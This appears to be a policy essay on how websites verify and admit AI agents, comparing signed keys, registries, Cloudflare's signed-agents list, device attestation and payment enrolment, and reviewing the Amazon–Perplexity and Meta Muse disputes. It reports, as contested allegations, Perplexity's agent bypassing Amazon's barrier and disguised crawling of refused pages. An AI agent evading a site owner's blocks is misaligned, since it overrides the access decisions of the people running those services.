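The first three tests concern getting in:

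| Design | Who issues the identifier? | Who decides whether it works? | What does entry cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-published keys | The operator, because it needs only a domain | Each website | A domain name and some software |
| Shared registries | The operator, and anyone can compile a list | Each website, by choosing its lists | Usually nothing more, though a list's owner could charge |
| Cloudflare's signed-agents list | The operator makes the key, and Cloudflare grants the label | Cloudflare decides who is on the list, and its customers decide what to do about it | An application, and compliance with Cloudflare's policy |
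| Name service backed by certificate authorities | A registration authority | Each verifier, by choosing which authorities to trust | A domain, two certificates and some DNS records |
| Enrolment with a payment network | The network | The network, then each merchant | Passing the network's checks |
| Device attestation | The maker of the device or its operating system | Each website, by choosing which makers to trust | An approved device with approved software |
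| Anonymous credentials | An anchor vouches for the visitor, and an issuer makes the credential | Each website, by choosing its anchors | Whatever the anchor requires, such as a subscription or $100 |

The other three concern staying in, and those left outside:

| Design | Unsigned agents | Does a good record carry over? | Revocation and appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-published keys | Each website decides | No, because each website keeps its own records | Each website blocks for itself, so a mistake costs the operator one site |
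| Shared registries | Each website decides, and some may admit only listed agents | Yes, among websites that use the list | The list's owner removes entries, but the operator can try another list |
| Cloudflare's signed-agents list | Cloudflare's detection tools judge them by other signs | Yes, across Cloudflare's network | Cloudflare, which described no outside appeal when it launched the list |
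| Name service backed by certificate authorities | Each verifier decides | The name does, but the log records registrations, not conduct | The authority revokes certificates, and another authority might issue new ones |
| Enrolment with a payment network | They can browse, but can't use the network's scheme for agents | Yes, among merchants in the scheme | The network, which also writes the rules |
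| Device attestation | They fail wherever a website requires the check | The device's status does, but it doesn't reflect conduct | The maker of the device or its operating system |
| Anonymous credentials | They may face lower limits or a login page | No, because websites can't link the visits | The website ends a credential, and the anchor can't tell whose it was |

Self-published keys do well on most of these tests, but a newcomer has to earn trust at every website separately. A shared record solves that problem but makes removal more serious. Suppose AgentCo's customers use 1,000 websites. An unfair block shuts AgentCo out of one website if each keeps its own records, but out of 300 if that many follow the same list.

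A few companies can control access even when there are many issuers. Several hundred certificate authorities can vouch for a website, but a handful of browser makers decide which of them to trust. The Agent Name Service has no equivalent of the browser makers yet. If one company's software came to check most agents' certificates, that company could decide which authorities to accept.

Visa and Mastercard already have rules about who can take card payments, and enrolling agents extends that power. Their control is narrower than in the other designs because it doesn't affect agents that make no payments, such as one that only compares fares. But an operator that sells shopping agents could go out of business if it lost its enrolment.

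### Registries that anyone can publish

A small website that receives a signed request from agentco.example can check the signature, but it may never have heard of AgentCo. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes that people publish registries of agents, much as volunteers already publish lists of crawlers' IP addresses. A registry is a plain text file:

```
# Travel agents that our member hotels have found reliable
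https://agentco.example/agent-card
https://faresearch.example/agent-card
```

Anyone can put such a file on a web server or email it. The airline's software can load several at once, perhaps one from a hotel association and another from a university.

Each address leads to a signature-agent card, a short description that the operator writes about itself. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, set out the fields. AgentCo's card might contain the following:

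```
Name:           AgentCo Travel
Contact:        support@agentco.example
Keys:           (address of its public keys)
Trigger:        fetcher (a user asked for the page)
Expected rate:  10 requests a second on average, 100 at most
Obeys:          robots.txt rules "Allow" and "Disallow"
```

Most fields are optional, and the airline has only AgentCo's word that they are accurate. A registry makes the claims more reliable if its owner has checked them. The contact address may be the most useful field, because a website that gets a sudden flood of requests can write to someone before blocking the requests.

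The draft is weaker on removal. When a registry's owner removes AgentCo, the registry can notify subscribed websites. The notice contains AgentCo's address and the word "delete", with no field for a reason, and the draft doesn't require the owner to tell AgentCo. The draft, by Guerreiro and colleagues at Cloudflare and Amazon, also lets the owner require a login so that outsiders can't see the entries. AgentCo could then lose access to many websites at once without being able to find out which registry had caused it.

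Some lists can have more influence than others even when anyone can publish one. Email has had public block lists since the 1990s, and anyone can start one, but a few, such as Spamhaus's, matter far more than the rest because so many mail providers consult them.

### Cloudflare's signed-agents list

Cloudflare introduced its own list in August 2025. Lee explains in *The age of agents* that an agent must meet three conditions to join. End users, rather than a single company, must generally direct it, the platform it runs on must sign its requests with Web Bot Auth, and the agent must comply with Cloudflare's policy for signed agents. Operators apply through a form in their Cloudflare account.

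The first four members were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and the remote browsing services Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Developers rent browsers from the last two to run their own agents, so a small developer may be able to be recognized by running on a listed platform. That makes entry easier, but it also gives developers a reason to stay with platforms Cloudflare has approved.

Cloudflare presents the list as a convenience for websites, which have to deal with people testing stolen card numbers as well as agents booking people's travel. Lee reports that customers asked for easier ways to admit particular bots while still blocking harmful ones. Few shops could investigate every operator themselves. With the list, an owner can set one rule for the whole group and can still refuse a listed agent or admit an unlisted one.

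Cloudflare also points out that nobody needs its permission to use the protocol or start a rival registry. It says it wants an open system that "doesn't lock in customers or small origins" (an origin is a website's own server). It expects websites to rely on third-party registries and to take their settings with them when they change providers. Anyone, customer or not, can look up which agents Cloudflare recognises and how much traffic it sees from each.

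The objection is that when the largest verifier runs a list, agent operators in practice need its permission. About a fifth of all websites use Cloudflare's network. An operator that wants to offer a general-purpose agent can't tell its customers to avoid a fifth of the web, so it has to apply, even if registries are voluntary under the protocol. A competing list doesn't help much unless those websites use it too.

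People raised this worry before the IETF had a working group on the subject. At a session in July 2025, representatives of Cloudflare, Google, OpenAI, the BBC and others explained why they wanted to authenticate bots. According to *webbotauth* (2025), a summary of the discussion, participants wanted to avoid centralisation, and some feared the work would push people towards companies that could provide the checks as a service. Participants also disagreed about whether the group should work on reputation systems.

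The IETF left the rating of agents out of the group's charter, so it avoided writing one official definition of a good agent, which would have been hard to agree on and easy to abuse. But websites still want ratings, so companies that already filter traffic will supply them under their own rules.

Cloudflare had used this power shortly before it launched the list. In August 2025 it accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to reach pages whose owners had refused them, and removed Perplexity from its older list of verified bots. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken requests made on behalf of individual users for crawling, and that some of the traffic was Browserbase's. Cloudflare both investigated the case and decided it, and no independent body could review the decision. Website owners may well prefer a fast decision to a fair hearing while a crawler is copying their pages,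 but an operator that was falsely accused could lose customers long before it persuaded Cloudflare to reverse the decision.

Cloudflare also competes in the market it judges. Its Browser Rendering service rents out remote browsers, as Browserbase and Anchor Browser do, and appears on the same list. Lee says Cloudflare always gives its own service's requests a bot score of 1, the score for traffic that is certainly automated, so the score doesn't disguise them as human visitors. But competitors have to trust that Cloudflare applies the membership policy equally.

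### Web Environment Integrity

Google proposed a different kind of check in 2023. Web Environment Integrity would have let a website ask whether a visitor was using a genuine device with unmodified software. A third party called an attester, such as Google Play on an Android phone, would have supplied the answer:

1. The web page asks the browser for a token and supplies data about the current request.
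2. The browser passes this to the attester, which examines the device and the software.
3. The attester signs a verdict that covers the same data, so nobody can reuse it for another request.
4. The website checks the signature and decides whether it trusts that attester.

The verdict would not have named the user. Google's engineers wanted to help websites detect fake ad views, automated social media accounts, and cheating in online games without collecting the detailed browser fingerprints they use now.

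The browser makers Mozilla, Brave and Vivaldi opposed the proposal, as did EFF and the Free Software Foundation. They mainly objected that people would need an attester's approval for the software on their own computers. Somebody with an unusual operating system or a modified browser could lose access to websites that would otherwise work. The developer of a new browser would have to convince Google, Apple or Microsoft, which all make competing browsers, that it was legitimate. Mozilla also worried about useful automated software, such as search crawlers, archiving tools and programs that help disabled people use the web.

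The engineers had foreseen part of this and considered having the browser withhold the verdict on a small share of visits, even from approved devices. Websites would then have a reason not to turn away everyone without a verdict, because they would lose some ordinary Chrome users. Critics replied that advertisers and banks would press Google to remove the safeguard, and that Google could remove it at any time.

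In November 2023 Google said it had heard the feedback and the Chrome team was no longer considering the proposal. Google turned to a narrower check for Android apps that display web content.

Apple had released a related system, Private Access Tokens, the year before with much less protest. Apple's servers check that a device is genuine, and issuers such as Cloudflare and Fastly then provide an anonymous token that lets the visitor skip a puzzle. Apple's system met less protest partly because most people didn't use Safari, so few websites could require the token without shutting out many visitors. Chrome had more than 60% of the browser market, so a check built into it could quickly have become compulsory.

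Device attestation also wouldn't let the airline tell whether a person or a program was acting. An agent built into an approved browser would pass, because the device and the browser would both be genuine, but AgentCo's own browser might fail even if it followed Ana's instructions perfectly. The check would therefore favour agents from the companies that make browsers and operating systems.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

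A website can also go to court to keep an agent out. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says that before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products couldn't use the store. Perplexity declined to add a User-Agent label that would have let Amazon recognise the agent and block it. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon added a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and Perplexity released a version that bypassed it within 24 hours. Amazon sued in November.

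The underlying dispute is whether a customer's consent is enough when the website has refused. Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Facebook users had given Power Ventures permission to use their accounts, but the Ninth Circuit held that the company violated the federal anti-hacking statute by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney applied the precedent to Perplexity and barred its agent, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports. The ban never took effect because the appeals court put it on hold the following week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

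When Amazon sued Perplexity, it said that a trespass is no less unlawful if it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity denied accessing Amazon's servers itself, saying that "the only relevant access" was "by users of the Comet browser" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The two sides also disagreed about whether the agent is comparable to an ordinary browser. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that Perplexity compared it to Safari filling in a customer's address and card number. Amazon replied that an ordinary browser displays pages passively, and that Perplexity itself had described its assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

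The Ninth Circuit did not choose between these comparisons. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person or company and considered the assistant a tool, so they treated the customer as the one who had accessed Amazon's computers. They also noted that under Amazon's reading, people might face criminal charges for using an AI browser.

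They therefore never had to decide whose permission counts. If Perplexity didn't access Amazon's computers, this statute didn't require it to have anyone's permission. The question would arise for an agent that runs on its operator's servers, and *Power Ventures* would be a much closer precedent for that case.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against an agent's rogue actions and that the decision weakened their ability to set terms for letting agents in (MLex, 2026). On September 10 the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the lower court, where Amazon filed its amended complaint on September 21.

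Perplexity could still lose there. At least at an early stage, the analytics company hiQ successfully resisted LinkedIn's claim that copying public profiles violated the same statute. But the lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Amazon can also act against its customers. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said that its decision doesn't impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), sees a difficult trade-off. If such terms are easy to enforce, people could break the law by accident unless they study the terms of every website they visit, but if the terms are hard to enforce, a website that has clearly refused an agent has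 little legal help.

### Should the website or the user decide?

Amazon relied on those terms when it began blocking Meta's Muse in September 2026. Constantin reports that the notice shown to shoppers said an unauthorized agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed." Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

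Some of Amazon's reasons concern Muse's conduct. Amazon told reporters that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details, and that it was scraping account data. Meta says that Muse keeps login details in secure storage and can't see people's passwords or payment methods. If Amazon is right about the logins, a customer's consent doesn't fully answer its objection, because the customer may not know how the agent stores a password, and Amazon may have to deal with any resulting fraud.

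Another complaint, this one commercial, is that agents skip the personalised recommendations on Amazon's pages. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who will control the customer relationship. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon was trying to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" people with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). The consultant Scot Wingo put it more neutrally in Modern Retail (2025), saying that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet."

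Amazon's spokesperson argued that apps that buy things for people should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. But Amazon hasn't always done this. Around Christmas 2025, Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon, suddenly received many orders from odd addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". According to Bloomberg's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026), an experimental Amazon tool had copied her listings and was buying from her shop for Amazon's customers. She welcomed the sales until people began to complain.

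Burzio and Amazon have the same argument for a right to refuse agents. A shop may have to handle returns and answer angry customers when an agent orders the wrong thing, and it can reasonably turn away an agent that sends too many requests. But a refusal by Amazon affects others more. Burzio's customers can buy notebooks elsewhere if it refuses Amazon's agent. If Amazon refuses every outside agent, an operator can't offer a general shopping assistant that includes the largest online shop in the US, and Amazon's own assistant faces less competition.

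The user's claim to choose her own agent is strongest when the agent works in her own browser and account and does only what she could do by hand. Many disabled people depend on software that reads and operates web pages for them, and few would accept each shop choosing which of those programs they use. The claim weakens as an agent acts less like a person at a keyboard, such as by checking 10,000 prices an hour or keeping copies of other people's reviews. A website can limit those activities for everyone without banning an agent by name.

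Courts may eventually settle some of this under competition law, but they haven't yet. The Ninth Circuit said that a ban would "impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026), but it was weighing the effects of an injunction, not deciding an antitrust claim. US antitrust law generally lets even a dominant company choose whom it deals with, a rule the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), leaving only narrow exceptions.

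European authorities have gone further in a related dispute involving Meta, whose own assistants Amazon shuts out. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta's decision to keep other companies' general-purpose chatbots off its WhatsApp tools for businesses. The same month, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the policy while it investigated.

The EU's Digital Markets Act also covers Amazon's marketplace. It requires Amazon to give customers, and third parties they authorise, continuous access to the data the customers generate there. An agent could use this right to read Ana's order history, but the right doesn't extend to placing an order.

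### What a standard can prevent, and what it can't

A protocol's design can help keep entry open. Web Bot Auth lets an operator publish its own keys, so no company can limit who gets them. A common registry format makes it easier for a website to replace one list with another. Anonymous credentials can hide who operates an agent, which makes it harder for an airline to single out a price-comparison agent it dislikes. The registry draft could also require that a removal notice give a reason and reach the operator.

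A standard has much less influence over how websites use it. Web Bot Auth doesn't stop a website from turning unsigned agents away. Signing helps an agent only at websites that treat signed agents better than unsigned ones. Amazon could use Web Bot Auth to block agents more accurately than it can now. Perplexity understood this risk when it declined to label its requests, as would any operator that expects to be refused.

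Market share can also give a few companies control, even when a design is open to others. Web Environment Integrity would have allowed many attesters, but phones already come with one from Apple or Google. Visa's protocol uses the same open signature standard as Web Bot Auth, but an operator still needs Visa's approval when a customer wants to pay by Visa. Cloudflare's format would let a website load registries from many publishers, but an owner who doesn't know any of them will probably use the registry that comes with the service.

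Defaults may therefore matter more than anything in the drafts. Most domain owners leave their DMARC settings alone, and website owners are unlikely to pay more attention to their settings for agents. In July 2025 Cloudflare changed the default for new customers so that AI crawlers need the owner's permission, which probably affected more websites than persuasion could have. Cloudflare could also set a default for shopping agents. If that default admits agents on Cloudflare's list and challenges the others, most owners will keep it, and AgentCo will need Cloudflare's approval even though every owner is free to change the setting.
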